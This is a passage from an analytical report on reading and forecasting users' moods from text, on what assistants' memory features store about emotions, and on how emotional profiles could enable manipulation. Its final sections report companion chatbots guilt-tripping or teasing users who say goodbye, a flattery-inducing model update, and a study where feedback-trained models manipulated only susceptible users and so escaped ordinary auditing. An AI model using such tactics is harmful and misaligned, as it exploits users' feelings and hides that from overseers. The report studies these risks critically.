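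The average errors were also large, at 1.5 points for the trained model and 1.7 for Llama. Three of the employees had day-to-day spreads of about 1.2 to 1.6 points. If their ratings followed a bell curve, guessing each person's own average every day would typically have missed by only 1.0 to 1.3 points. A system can therefore recognise that today is better than yesterday but still misjudge how good either day was. A few ratings from the user would help to correct that error.

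Such results also depend on how researchers divide their data. Ganesan, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *From Word Sequences to Behavioral Sequences*, studied video diaries from people in a health programme connected with the World Trade Center, who also rated their post-traumatic stress symptoms each day. In a subset of 20 people, the researchers assigned diary entries to training and testing at random, so entries by the same people appeared in both. A model then predicted the ratings more accurately than the group's average did, with errors of 0.52 against 0.66 on a five-point scale. When tested on people whose diaries were not in the training data, the same kind of model did worse than the average (0.76 against 0.62).

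For later days from people in the training data, the overall correlation was 0.66. The model's averages for each person correlated with the true averages at 0.96, but the correlation within people was only 0.30. The model had mostly learned which people had severe symptoms. Ganesan and colleagues measured symptoms rather than mood, so the gap between these two correlations could be different for mood.

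### Why a correlation of 0.62 can mean so little

In the contest's forecasting task, each system predicted how much a worker's rating would change from one text to the next. The test used one change from each of 46 workers. The last column in the table gives the average error for valence, in points on the five-level scale.

| What the forecast used | Valence correlation | Arousal correlation | Valence error |
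|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (always forecasts no change) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.26 |
| Text, user identity and recent ratings | 0.32 | 0.28 | 1.37 |
| Latest rating only | 0.62 | 0.67 | 1.17 |
| Several recent ratings (Noor and colleagues) | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.05 |
| Recent ratings and user identity (Hryhoryeva and colleagues) | 0.68 | 0.68 | 1.12 |

Noor and colleagues conclude that estimating current mood depends mainly on understanding text, and that predicting future changes depends mainly on tracking past ratings. The first claim is well supported. The evidence for the second is correlations of 0.62 and 0.67, which mostly reflect the statistical effect of regression to the mean rather than foresight.

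The effect appears in rolls of a die, where the next roll will probably be higher after a 1 and lower after a 6. Forecasts of each change based only on the current roll would have a correlation of 0.71 with the actual changes, even though nobody can predict the next roll.

The same calculation works for moods. Suppose that a series of ratings is stationary, meaning that its average, its variance (σ²) and the correlation between neighbouring ratings (φ) stay the same over time. If x(t) is the current rating, the change is x(t+1) − x(t), and:

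covariance of current rating and change = φσ² − σ² = −(1 − φ)σ²

variance of change = σ² + σ² − 2φσ² = 2(1 − φ)σ²

Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives:

correlation of current rating and change = −√((1 − φ)/2)

When nothing carries over, φ is 0 and the correlation is −0.71, meaning that high ratings tend to come before falls and low ratings before rises. A forecasting model can reverse the sign and score 0.71. The score would drop to 0.59 with φ at 0.3, and to 0.22 with φ at 0.9. The longer a person's moods last, the worse this kind of forecast appears to be, even though their next mood is easier to predict.

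Across all the workers, neighbouring valence ratings correlated at 0.337. With that correlation, the formula gives an expected score of 0.58, close to the 0.62 that Noor and colleagues observed. For arousal, a correlation of 0.239 gives an expected score of 0.62, compared with an observed 0.67. Gaps of this size are unremarkable with only 46 forecasts, because the 95% margin of error around a score of 0.62 runs from about 0.40 to 0.77.

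Even the 0.337 is mostly not emotional inertia. When researchers pool many people's ratings, cheerful people have high ratings followed by high ratings and gloomy people have low ratings followed by low ones, whether or not anyone's mood carries over. The pooled correlation should be:

share of variance between users + (share within users × carry-over within users)

For valence, stable differences between users made up 0.327 of the variance, and the average carry-over within users was 0.004. The formula gives 0.327 + (0.673 × 0.004), or 0.33, almost exactly the pooled figure. The correlation was still 0.28 for ratings three texts apart, whereas carry-over alone would have reduced it to 0.04. For arousal, the formula gives only 0.12, compared with the actual correlation of 0.239. But that correlation didn't fade over three texts either, which again suggests lasting differences between people.

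The current valence rating therefore explains only about 11% of the variation in the next one (0.337 squared), and nearly all of that comes from knowing who is generally cheerful. A forecaster that knew every worker's true average and latest rating would score 0.71 on the contest's test even if no mood carried over from one rating to the next. None of the systems in the table reached that level, so their scores are not evidence that they detected anything beyond a return to each person's usual mood. A person-mean baseline would have shown this, but the contest did not include one for forecasting.

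The workers' moods may sometimes have lasted, even though the measured carry-over was near zero. Short records make carry-over look smaller than it is, by roughly one divided by the number of ratings. For someone with the median 14 texts, a true value of about 0.1 would tend to appear as zero. The gaps between texts were also long and irregular, with a median of 6.5 hours and some gaps of weeks, and the models treated every gap as one step. At the daytime rates that Lücke and colleagues measured, less than a tenth of a deviation in mood would remain after 6.5 hours. A system that checked every hour would find more carry-over.

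### Whether words add anything to a forecast

The poor results for text also need careful interpretation. A simple formula that used the latest rating scored 0.62 for valence, and adding a numerical summary of the current text lowered this to 0.43. Extra information can't make the latest rating less informative, so the more likely explanation is overfitting. The text added hundreds of numbers for each entry, and the models had only about 2,500 changes to learn from.

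Results from Hryhoryeva and colleagues support that reading. When they added text to a small neural network, its best score on the development data barely changed for valence (0.62 with text, 0.63 without) and fell somewhat for arousal (0.61 with text, 0.65 without). A large language model that forecast directly from past texts and ratings scored 0.47 for valence and 0.61 for arousal, no better than the formula that used only the latest rating. Nobody in this contest showed that words improve a forecast, but the large losses from adding text are better evidence about the models than about the words.

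Ganesan and colleagues found that a longer run of diaries improved forecasts of the next day's symptoms. However, they compared the forecasts with the average of the training data, not with each person's own average. The longer run may simply have helped the model estimate how severe each person's symptoms usually were.

The contest's question, "How are you feeling?", also limited what the words could contribute, because it invites an answer about the present. Some workers mentioned the future anyway. One wrote that they were relaxed after the gym, excited about a Halloween party that night and likely to be tired afterwards. Five hours later, the same worker listed both "tired" and "excited" among their feelings. Moeck and colleagues found that knowing about an expected event helps people forecast their own feelings, but none of these text studies measured how much that knowledge improves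 a system's forecast.

### From diaries to conversations with an assistant

Participants in diary studies are asked to talk about their feelings, while most requests to an assistant are about something else. If Ruth pastes in a spreadsheet and asks for a formula, her message may contain hundreds of words and almost nothing about her mood. Koch and colleagues' masking test suggests that ordinary words can still reveal something, but even the masked recordings were answers to a question about thoughts and feelings. The accuracy figures from diaries are therefore best treated as estimates of what a system might achieve when users talk about themselves.

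Users vary greatly in how much emotional content their conversations contain. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, ran automated checks for emotional cues on more than three million conversations and found that a small number of users produced a disproportionate share of the cues. An assistant may have too little evidence to infer many people's moods, but for a minority it may have far more than any diary study collected. An average across all users would hide how much can be inferred about that minority.

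Another problem is that people may mention their feelings mainly when something is wrong. Suppose that over 30 days Ruth has 20 good days, with an average valence of 7, and 10 bad days, with an average of 4. Her true average is 6. If she mentions her feelings on two of the good days and six of the bad ones, the average of those eight days is 4.75. A system could interpret every message correctly and still record Ruth as much unhappier than she is. More months of conversation would not correct the error, because she would still mention her feelings mostly on bad days.

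Silence may also be informative. Ganesan and colleagues note that missing responses are rarely random and can be related to how people are doing. But a gap in Ruth's messages could mean that she is depressed, on holiday or using a different assistant. A system would need an independent way to tell these apart before treating a gap as a symptom.

An assistant can change a user's mood and the way they write. In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025), people who discussed assigned topics with a chatbot reported feeling happier afterwards than people who wrote journal entries about them, particularly when the topic was negative. An upset first message may therefore be a poor guide to how the user feels 20 minutes later. Users' wording can also become more positive without a matching change in reported mood. *GenAI-DBT* (2026), a pilot trial of a chatbot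 for teaching mindfulness skills, found a larger positive shift in the tone of users' messages than with a general chatbot, but no statistically significant difference between the groups in self-rated mood, though a pilot could easily miss a real one. A company that judged its assistant by the tone of users' messages might still conclude that it was making people happier when it had mainly changed how they wrote.

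Newer models will probably read some of these conversations better than the diary studies suggest, especially where meaning depends on irony or on something the user said weeks ago. But the possible gain is limited. GPT-5 was no better at valence than a much smaller and older model, which suggests that much of the remaining error comes from the texts and the ratings. If about 64% of the variation within a person is real, as Zhu and colleagues estimated for negative affect, even a perfect reading would correlate with the ratings at only about 0.80. The systems in the contest reached nearly 0.60 for valence.

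No published study appears to have measured how well a model can read or forecast moods from everyday use of an assistant. A limited search found none that pairs people's ordinary chatbot logs with experience sampling. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) came closest. It describes an experiment in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks and exchanged more than 300,000 messages. But the researchers required the daily sessions and gave many participants a topic for each one. They mainly measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, not how mood changed within a day.

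In a proper test, researchers would ask consenting users to rate their mood several times a day for some months, including on days when they didn't open the assistant. They could then check whether the system's mood readings follow each user's ups and downs, and whether its forecasts are more accurate than that user's recent average.

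## Finding out what an assistant stores about a user's emotions

An assistant can follow a user's moods over months only if it keeps what the user wrote, or something derived from it. Anyone who wanted to check what it keeps would probably start with the settings page that lists what the assistant remembers. These saved notes are only one of the ways an assistant carries information between conversations, and another may reveal more about the user's feelings.

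### How an assistant remembers

A language model by itself doesn't retain anything from one conversation to the next. The software around it stores text and adds some of it to the model's input along with the user's new message.

The simplest method is to save notes. While Ruth is chatting, the model writes down something that may be useful later, such as "Ruth reports to a manager named Dana". The software adds this note to a list that the model can use in later conversations. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, ChatGPT began saving notes in April 2024, but many went out of date. A note that a user was about to visit Singapore could still be there long after the trip.

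An assistant can also search the old conversations themselves. If Ruth asks what she decided about her report, the software looks for related passages in her past chats and gives them to the model. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes this feature, which is available to paying users of its assistant, Claude. A search can find anything Ruth wrote, including remarks that didn't seem worth noting.

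A third method is the periodic summary. OpenAI uses a background process, which it calls dreaming, to read many conversations and write an overview of the user. It introduced the first version in April 2025 and began releasing a much more capable one in June 2026. The process revises the overview as time passes, so that "going to Singapore in July" becomes "went to Singapore in July". It could also pick up a pattern that no single conversation shows, such as Ruth feeling low after every meeting with her manager.

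Notes and summaries can both contain inferences that the user never stated. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025) describes a system designed to make such inferences. A language model turns observations of a person, such as screenshots of their computer, into short statements about the person, each with a confidence score. When new observations arrive, the system retrieves related statements and revises them. In one example, someone's edits to a draft keep stalling and they switch to reading related work, so the system infers that they are struggling with a colleague's feedback on the draft.

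The same steps would work on chat messages. After Ruth's message about the harsh email, such a system might store "Ruth's manager criticised her report" with a confidence of 9 out of 10, and "Ruth is unusually sensitive to criticism" with a confidence of 3. Another complaint two weeks later might raise the second score to 6. If Ruth then mentioned that two colleagues had resigned because of the same manager, that score should fall, because the manager's behaviour would explain both bad days. These scores would help an inspector separate what Ruth reported from what the model guessed. But they are the model's own estimates, so someone would need to check whether statements with a score of 6 are right about 60% of the time.

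### What ChatGPT's saved notes contained

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined notes that ChatGPT had saved about its users. The researchers recruited 80 people, mostly in Europe and the United States, who had used ChatGPT for at least 90 days and in at least 100 conversations. The participants requested copies of their data under the European Union's data protection law and donated them to the study. The data from 65 of them included saved notes, 2,050 in total.

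ChatGPT created 96% of the notes without an explicit request from the user to remember or forget something. Only 84 notes followed such a request. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, September 2026) found that 95% of 7,051 notes about 766 users in four other countries (Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan) also followed no explicit request.

Both studies detected requests by searching for words such as "remember" and "save", though Zaman and Hoque also allowed for misspellings and included phrases in Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu. These searches might have missed a request such as "I'm vegetarian, so keep that in mind". The true share of unrequested notes may therefore be somewhat lower than reported, but missed requests would have to be very common to change the overall finding.

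Dash and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to identify notes about users' mental states. On a sample that two of the researchers also labelled, its labels matched theirs 93% of the time. It found psychological content in 52% of the notes. The examples below paraphrase notes from the study.

| Type of content | Example | Share of psychological notes | Share of all notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desires | Wants to make meaningful changes in his life | 73% | 38% |
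| Intentions | Plans to work on self-regulation | 16% | 8% |
| Emotions | Has felt lonely at times, despite having friends and family | 14% | 7% |
| Beliefs | Relies heavily on ChatGPT's advice, having little access to doctors | 11% | 6% |
| Knowledge | Has learned what a Gantt chart is | 7% | 4% |
| Perceptions | Finds that marijuana helps them slow down | 7% | 4% |
| Non-literal communication | Compares their hair to a basket of bananas | 2% | 1% |

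Some notes fall into more than one category, so the shares add up to more than 100%. Notes about desires still outnumber notes about emotions by about five to one. This fits OpenAI's stated aim of saving lasting details rather than passing ones.

The notes are much too sparse to track anyone's moods. About 150 of them mentioned an emotion, just over two per person for people who had used ChatGPT for at least three months. Modeling emotional dynamics requires dozens of dated observations, and a note like "has felt lonely at times" doesn't record when the person felt lonely or how badly.

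A single note can still be revealing. One described a user's fear of failure, particularly when making major career decisions. It includes both a feeling and its trigger, which would be part of an emotional profile. Someone could use it to pressure the user without knowing their day-to-day moods.

Most notes stayed close to what users had written. GPT-4o compared the notes with each user's full history and classified 77% as repeating or paraphrasing the user's words and 14% as following logically from them. It classified the remaining 9% as weakly supported or unsupported, though some of those may have come from uploaded files that it couldn't access. In one case, a user asked for bands like Nirvana and ChatGPT recorded that the user liked Nirvana. That guess is harmless, but a similar guess about feelings might not be. If Ruth asked how to cope with panic attacks on behalf of her sister,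 ChatGPT might record that Ruth has panic attacks.

Zaman and Hoque argue that ChatGPT's memory also turns temporary complaints into lasting traits, for example by recording that a user has a persistent cough. Their counts support this only in part. Physical symptoms were the main health disclosure in about 3.4% of conversations but only 1.8% of notes, so many passing complaints were never saved. Stigmatised conditions, which here cover mental health, reproductive health, sexually transmitted infections and substance use, accounted for about 1.7% of conversations and 1.9% of notes. ChatGPT therefore seems to have been less likely to save a physical symptom than a stigmatised condition. If it summarised Ruth's bad week as "suffers from anxiety about work", that description could remain long after the week was over.

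### Why saved notes can miss an emotional profile

Suppose an inspector opens Ruth's saved notes and finds only her job title, her sister's name and her preference for short answers. The inspector could correctly report that the notes contain no emotional profile. But if the assistant can search Ruth's old chats, someone with access to her account could ask it what upsets her and how quickly she recovers. The assistant might find her message about the email, her remark the next morning that she felt better and a dozen similar exchanges, and write the profile in its reply. If it saved nothing afterwards, her notes would not change.

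An AI model could read everything a typical user has written at once, without having to search for the relevant parts. The median user in Zaman and Hoque's study had sent 427 messages, which would be about 43,000 words at 100 words each. According to *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026), Google's Gemini 3 can take in a million tokens (words and word fragments) at once, which is roughly 700,000 English words.

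Dash and colleagues also showed that other models can produce notes of this kind. Given examples from just five users, three openly available models wrote notes that scored roughly 0.6 for similarity to ChatGPT's, where 1 means identical in meaning. ChatGPT had saved notes in response to only 2,050 of the 22,971 messages studied. Dash and colleagues concluded that taking notes on every message would have revealed even more sensitive information than ChatGPT had saved.

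A profile built on demand could easily mislead. People may mention their feelings mostly on bad days, and a search for things that upset Ruth would skew the evidence further by leaving out the times when criticism didn't bother her. Even if every quotation were accurate, the profile could make her seem much more fragile than she is.

A company could also store a profile as numbers rather than words. Noor and colleagues' system for reading moods learned a set of numbers for each known user, and those numbers would mean nothing to someone who saw them on a settings page. The companies' public descriptions of memory don't mention storing moods this way, but an inspector could not rule it out by reading saved notes.

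ChatGPT's memory has become harder to inspect since researchers collected the data for these studies. Both studies examined a list of individual notes. Zaman and Hoque report that this list was no longer the default by September 2026. Users now see a summary, although some can switch back to the list. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the summary may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for it or derived from sources that ChatGPT doesn't display individually. Zaman and Hoque also believe that users' data exports no longer include the notes. If so, outside researchers couldn't use exports to repeat either study on the current system.

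### What models can infer from old chats

A model can infer things from a chat history that the user never stated. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) used the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in the same four countries. The researchers removed messages in which users explicitly described their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, then asked an openly available Llama model to infer each person's country, gender and age group from the rest.

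The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group on weighted F1, where 1 is perfect and larger groups count for more. Always guessing the most common answer would have scored much lower. Most of the information about country and gender was already in the first 5% of a person's history, so deleting old chats might not prevent such inferences.

The model's errors followed stereotypes. It tended to classify users as male if they discussed technical topics and as American if they wrote fluent English. It classified half of the women as men and didn't correctly identify anyone aged 45 or over. A model that inferred emotions might make comparable mistakes, such as mistaking one culture's blunt writing style for anger, though Zaman and Garimella did not test this.

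That study didn't cover personality either. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (2024), Peters, Cerf and Matz had people chat with a bot built on GPT-4, which then estimated their scores on five broad personality traits. The estimates correlated with their questionnaire scores at an average of about 0.44 when the bot was told to draw out relevant information, and about 0.22 when the conversation was more natural. At 0.22, the estimates accounted for only about 5% of the variation in people's scores. The conversations were arranged for research, so the study doesn't show how much a model could learn from months of ordinary requests.

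The closest evidence on mood still comes from diaries and voice notes. Koch and colleagues' masking test suggests that even if a company deletes sentences such as "I feel anxious", the remaining text may be enough to estimate a user's mood.

### What companies say they remember

What an assistant saves can differ from what the company's documents describe. In June 2026, OpenAI's *How does "Reference saved memories" work?* described saved memories as details that users had "explicitly asked" ChatGPT to remember. The two studies of saved notes found that users had explicitly requested only about one in twenty. OpenAI now acknowledges on its main help page that ChatGPT can also save notes without being asked.

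The table compares ChatGPT and Claude with three other assistants. The details for Gemini and Meta AI come partly from help pages that Google and Meta had online in March 2026. Those for Replika, an AI companion app, come from its help pages, including *Profile Information*.

| Assistant | What it can draw on | Stated limits on sensitive content | What users can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Past chats, saved notes, files, connected apps such as Gmail | Sensitive information may appear if the user has shared it | A summary and some of the sources behind a reply |
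| Claude | Topics saved during chats; past chats, for paying users | Doesn't save health, beliefs or similar topics unless the user opts in; never saves some items, such as criminal history | All saved topics, and links to the past chats it uses |
| Gemini | Past chats; Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search, if the user connects them | Aims not to make unprompted assumptions about sensitive matters such as health | Sources or explanations for some replies |
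| Meta AI | Saved details, profile information, activity on Meta's products | May save some topics only on request | A list of saved details |
| Replika | Profile details, interests, facts about the user's friends and family | Has told users not to share sensitive information they don't want processed | Stored facts in a Memory tab |

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta don't say in these documents whether their assistants save information about mood. Anthropic's default exclusion covers health, so it should apply to a note that Ruth has an anxiety disorder. It is less clear whether it would apply to a note that she gets anxious before performance reviews, which describes a trigger without naming an illness.

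The companies also apply their limits at different stages. Anthropic restricts what Claude saves as notes, but its help page doesn't describe a similar restriction on searching past chats. If Ruth has discussed her depression with Claude, Claude may still be able to find that conversation even if it saved no note about it. Google's limit applies to the assumptions Gemini makes in its replies, and Gemini will discuss sensitive data if the user asks. ChatGPT users can select "Don't mention this again", which makes ChatGPT less likely to mention the information but doesn't delete it. A company could therefore keep its promise about sensitive topics while its assistant still had access to the information needed for an emotional profile.

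An assistant that draws on more than conversations can still misunderstand the user. *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026) gives the example of a parent with hundreds of photos from a golf course. Gemini might conclude that the parent loves golf, when the parent goes because their son plays. Venkatachary adds that Gemini may miss a divorce or a death in the family and suggest an anniversary dinner with a former partner. An assistant with the same gap in its emotional profile of a widow could treat her grief as an unexplained change in mood. Google also trains its models on the summaries and inferences that Gemini uses to answer prompts, though Woodward says the company first takes steps to filter or obscure personal data.

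Deleting a conversation doesn't always delete what an assistant learned from it. In both ChatGPT and Claude, a saved note can remain after the user deletes the chat it came from, though Anthropic's older system removed deleted conversations from its summary of the user. To make Gemini forget something it found in a connected app, users must delete every chat that mentions it and disconnect the app. Replika describes its memory as working "without retaining a permanent record of your conversations". But according to the Mozilla Foundation's *Replika*, a review of the app's privacy practices, the company's policy allowed it to use de-identified chat content to improve its services and develop marketing strategies. The policy may have changed since then.

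OpenAI also keeps some information about users' distress separately from ordinary memory. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs that a user might harm themselves or someone else. A model trained for safety work writes them, and OpenAI says it keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern. In OpenAI's own tests, the summaries averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy.

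Turning off memory doesn't stop ChatGPT from using context for safety in rare, high-risk situations. OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify how long the company keeps the summaries or whether users can read them. An inspector who checked only a user's memory page could therefore miss the summaries most directly about the user's emotional state.

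## Judging how far an emotional profile could be used to manipulate

An assistant that remembers a user's fear of failure could reassure them the night before an interview, or it could use the same memory to sell them a coaching course. Judging the danger requires criteria for which uses are manipulative and evidence of how much a profile reveals beyond the user's latest message.

### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

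Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Persuasion, by contrast, offers reasons the person can weigh. If Ruth is struggling with a long report and her assistant suggests a paid plan, explaining that it handles longer documents, it is persuading her. The same suggestion becomes manipulation if the assistant waits until she is upset, because she agrees to more things then, and she has no idea that it does this.

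In *(Online) Manipulation* (2022), Michael Klenk argues that manipulation doesn't have to be hidden. People usually recognise a guilt trip, for example, and may give in anyway. In Klenk's view, manipulators are careless about reasons. They choose a method because it works, without trying to show the other person why they should act.

If manipulation has to be hidden, telling Ruth that her mood affects which offers she sees would remove much of the problem. On Klenk's account, a system that openly exploited her bad afternoons could still be manipulating her. His account also better fits software that has learned by trial and error to make people feel guilty, since nobody may have intended that result. But it may be too broad. An advertiser who picks cheerful music because it sells is also indifferent to reasons, and few people would want to ban that. Secretly timing an offer to coincide with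 a user's distress is manipulative on both accounts, so it is a clear case for anyone deciding what to permit.

An emotional profile could help an assistant manipulate a user by showing when to press them, which feeling to appeal to, or how to make them more dependent.

### Choosing the moment

In the best-documented cases of emotional pressure from chatbots, users' own goodbyes reveal when to apply it. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines how companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or partners, respond to these goodbyes. In logs from two chatbots and an earlier experiment, about 12% to 23% of conversations contained a goodbye, and longer conversations were more likely to contain one.

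The researchers then collected 1,200 replies to farewells, 200 from each of six popular apps. GPT-4o played the user, although the abstract calls these farewells real. The model exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and then sent a line such as "I think I'll log off now". Across the five commercial apps, 37.4% of the replies were manipulative, with rates from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. Some companions complained that the user was leaving too soon or claimed to exist only for them. Others hinted at something they hadn't yet revealed, or described grabbing the user's arm. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, gave no manipulative replies, so companion apps can evidently work without these tactics.

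None of these tactics required an emotional profile. The researchers opened a new account or conversation each time to prevent memories from carrying over, and the tactics still appeared after only four exchanges.

De Freitas and colleagues ran experiments with more than 3,300 American adults to find out whether the tactics work. Two of the experiments, with 2,321 people in total, measured engagement. In the first, participants chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones. They could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes.

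The most effective reply hinted that the chatbot had one more thing to say. People who received it sent an average of 3.6 further messages, compared with 0.23 after a neutral goodbye, and stayed for 98 seconds instead of 16. The paper's headline claim that manipulation increased engagement by up to 14 times comes from this comparison. The multiple is large because hardly anyone answers a neutral goodbye. The absolute gain was about three messages and 80 seconds.

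Curiosity explained part of the effect of the hint, and anger explained some of the extra messages after each of the five manipulative replies. Enjoyment didn't explain the extra engagement. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing, and about three-quarters of those people had repeated that they wanted to leave.

The second experiment tested whether the hint worked better after a longer conversation. It was about equally effective after five minutes and after 15, though ten extra minutes can't show the effect of months of shared history. The hint relies on curiosity, which doesn't depend on a close relationship, but De Freitas and colleagues think that tactics based on guilt might work better in one.

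Manipulation can also drive customers away. In a further experiment, 1,137 people read one of the exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 74 when the chatbot grabbed the user's arm and 46 when it gave a neutral reply. For the hint it was 43, which was not significantly different from the neutral reply, even though readers saw the hint as more manipulative. These were only stated intentions about an imaginary app. Still, the hint was the tactic that kept people longest, and it did not measurably increase readers' intention to leave, so companies can't be relied on to avoid it out of self-interest.

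Long-term modeling would let a system act when the user hasn't revealed anything. It might offer Ruth a subscription on a quiet afternoon because it expects her to feel low. Such forecasts are weak, though, and a remembered date such as her performance review would probably be more useful. The system could also use her past reactions without forecasting anything. If Ruth has stayed three times after a hint and left every time the chatbot pleaded with her, it could choose the hint.

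### Choosing the appeal

When Ruth writes that her manager harshly criticized her report, any assistant could promote a writing tool by promising that she'll never be embarrassed like that again. An assistant with a profile of her emotions could make the same appeal weeks later, when she has only asked for a template. Whether that would work depends on how much more persuasive tailored messages are than good general ones, and the evidence is mixed.

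*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) summarises two studies in which personalised persuasion by AI had clear advantages. In the first, by Matz and colleagues, personalised ChatGPT messages influenced people more than non-personalised ones. The research involved 1,788 participants and covered topics such as exercise and charitable giving. In the second, by Salvi and colleagues, 900 people took part in debates. GPT-4 with personal information about its opponents had 81% higher odds of persuading them than a human without such information. But this comparison changes both the persuader and the information, so it doesn't show how much the information contributed.

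A much larger study found that personalising arguments made them only slightly more persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. They tried three ways of personalising, using people's existing opinions and, in some versions, details such as age and party. On average, personalising moved people 0.43 points further on a 100-point scale, and no method added more than one point. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with just telling it to be persuasive. The most effective methods also made the models' claims less accurate, so an assistant could mislead people quite successfully without knowing anything about them.

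Pooling the existing studies doesn't resolve the disagreement. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) found that AI and humans were about equally persuasive across seven studies. However, it compared AI with humans rather than personalised messages with general ones, and only one of its 12 comparisons involved personalised messages.

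Personalising can also backfire if the profile is wrong. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, sorted Americans into 24 groups by age, gender, politics and religiosity. Each person saw charity appeals written for their own group, for a contrasting group and for a general audience, and could donate from a ten-cent bonus. Appeals written for the reader's own group had an advantage in one experiment, and appeals written for a contrasting group did worse in the other. An emotional profile based mostly on Ruth's bad days could lead to similar mistakes. Those mistakes would make the profile less valuable to a seller, but Ruth would still have to put up with the misjudged appeals.

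None of these studies adapted messages to how people felt at the time, but one experiment came closer. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) gave 24 people virtual-reality headsets that measured heart rate and pupil size. Each person had four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions they held. In two of the conversations, the chatbot received figures showing how much the person's heart rate and pupil size had varied during each turn. The researchers told it to infer the person's state and adapt its tone without mentioning the signals. Participants learned only after the second conversation that the chatbot could use these signals.

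In the first two conversations, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness 3.75 out of 7 on average when it received the signals and 2.33 when it didn't. Across all four, participants moved at least one point towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of 46 without it. These counts exclude three conversations in which the participant started with a neutral opinion. After participants learned about the sensing, the difference in ratings fell from 1.42 points to 0.33. There was no clear evidence that knowing about it made their opinions move less. But everyone learned this at the halfway point, so the effect of knowing can't be separated from the effect of having already had two conversations. One participant knew that the chatbot was using the signals but couldn't tell how.

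These are large effects for such limited data, and they may not come from reading emotions. Sensing changed the chatbot's instructions as well as its data, so a chatbot that guessed at people's feelings might have been just as persuasive. In a preliminary check, judges saw adaptation to emotion in 99.6% of their assessments when the model had both the data and the instructions, compared with 15.1% with instructions alone and 2.8% with data alone. The signals therefore did affect the replies, but the judges weren't assessing persuasiveness, and nobody checked whether the chatbot had identified emotions correctly. It also asked fewer questions when sensing was on, and people may have been responding to its more assertive style. The small university-based sample and single older model are further reasons to wait for a replication.

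The chatbot in this experiment used live signals and did not forecast moods or keep a long-term profile. The results suggest that reading someone's state during a conversation could increase an assistant's influence, but they do not show whether months of emotional records would increase it further.

### Deepening dependence

Long memory may matter most for building dependence, which takes time. An AI companion that learned Ruth was lonely on Sunday evenings could start a conversation each Sunday and gradually become her main source of comfort. It would then have more influence over her whatever her mood, and its maker could raise the price.

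Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, tested some of the early stages of this. The Google DeepMind researchers had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot once a day for five days. One group's chatbot remembered nothing between sessions, another's had summaries of earlier conversations, and a third's had information from a questionnaire. People felt closer to the chatbot as the days passed, but memory had no detectable effect on how close they felt. It also didn't make them more likely to accept impossible suggestions in a test of over-reliance. They may have accepted slightly more plausible suggestions, but that result is from an exploratory analysis.

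Memory may have led people to reveal more. The number of personal disclosures rose over the five days in every group, and rose faster in the group whose chatbot remembered earlier conversations. The difference was small and came from an exploratory analysis. People in the group with memory didn't report deeper or more intimate conversations. If the effect is real, memory could create a loop in which users disclose more to an assistant that remembers more, giving it a fuller profile without noticing any change.

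Some signs of dependence appeared even without memory. People became less comfortable asking other people for advice both when their chatbot had no personal information and when it remembered earlier conversations. Akbulut and colleagues also describe an earlier trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which access to past chats didn't make a chatbot more appealing or affect users' emotional health, but did make people more likely to see it as a friend than as a tool.

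These findings are only mildly reassuring about emotional profiles. The DeepMind study lasted five days and tested a chatbot that remembered facts users had stated, with instructions not to speculate beyond what they had shared. After a pilot, the researchers also changed the instructions to stop the chatbot from intensifying the emotional content of conversations. None of these studies tested what happens when a company uses inferred moods to keep people talking for months, and the results could be different.

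### Influence that nobody intended

An assistant could learn to exploit users' feelings even if its makers never wanted it to. Companies train assistants partly on users' approval, and people often approve of flattery and agreement. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model excessively flattering. The company's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), attributes this partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had also seen memory make the flattery worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that it did so generally.

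In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on the approval of simulated users. In some tests only 2% of those users were susceptible to manipulation, yet the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving properly with most of the others. An auditor who tried the system as an ordinary user would probably have missed the problem. Real users may not react as the simulated ones did, but an emotional profile would give a model more clues to who is susceptible.

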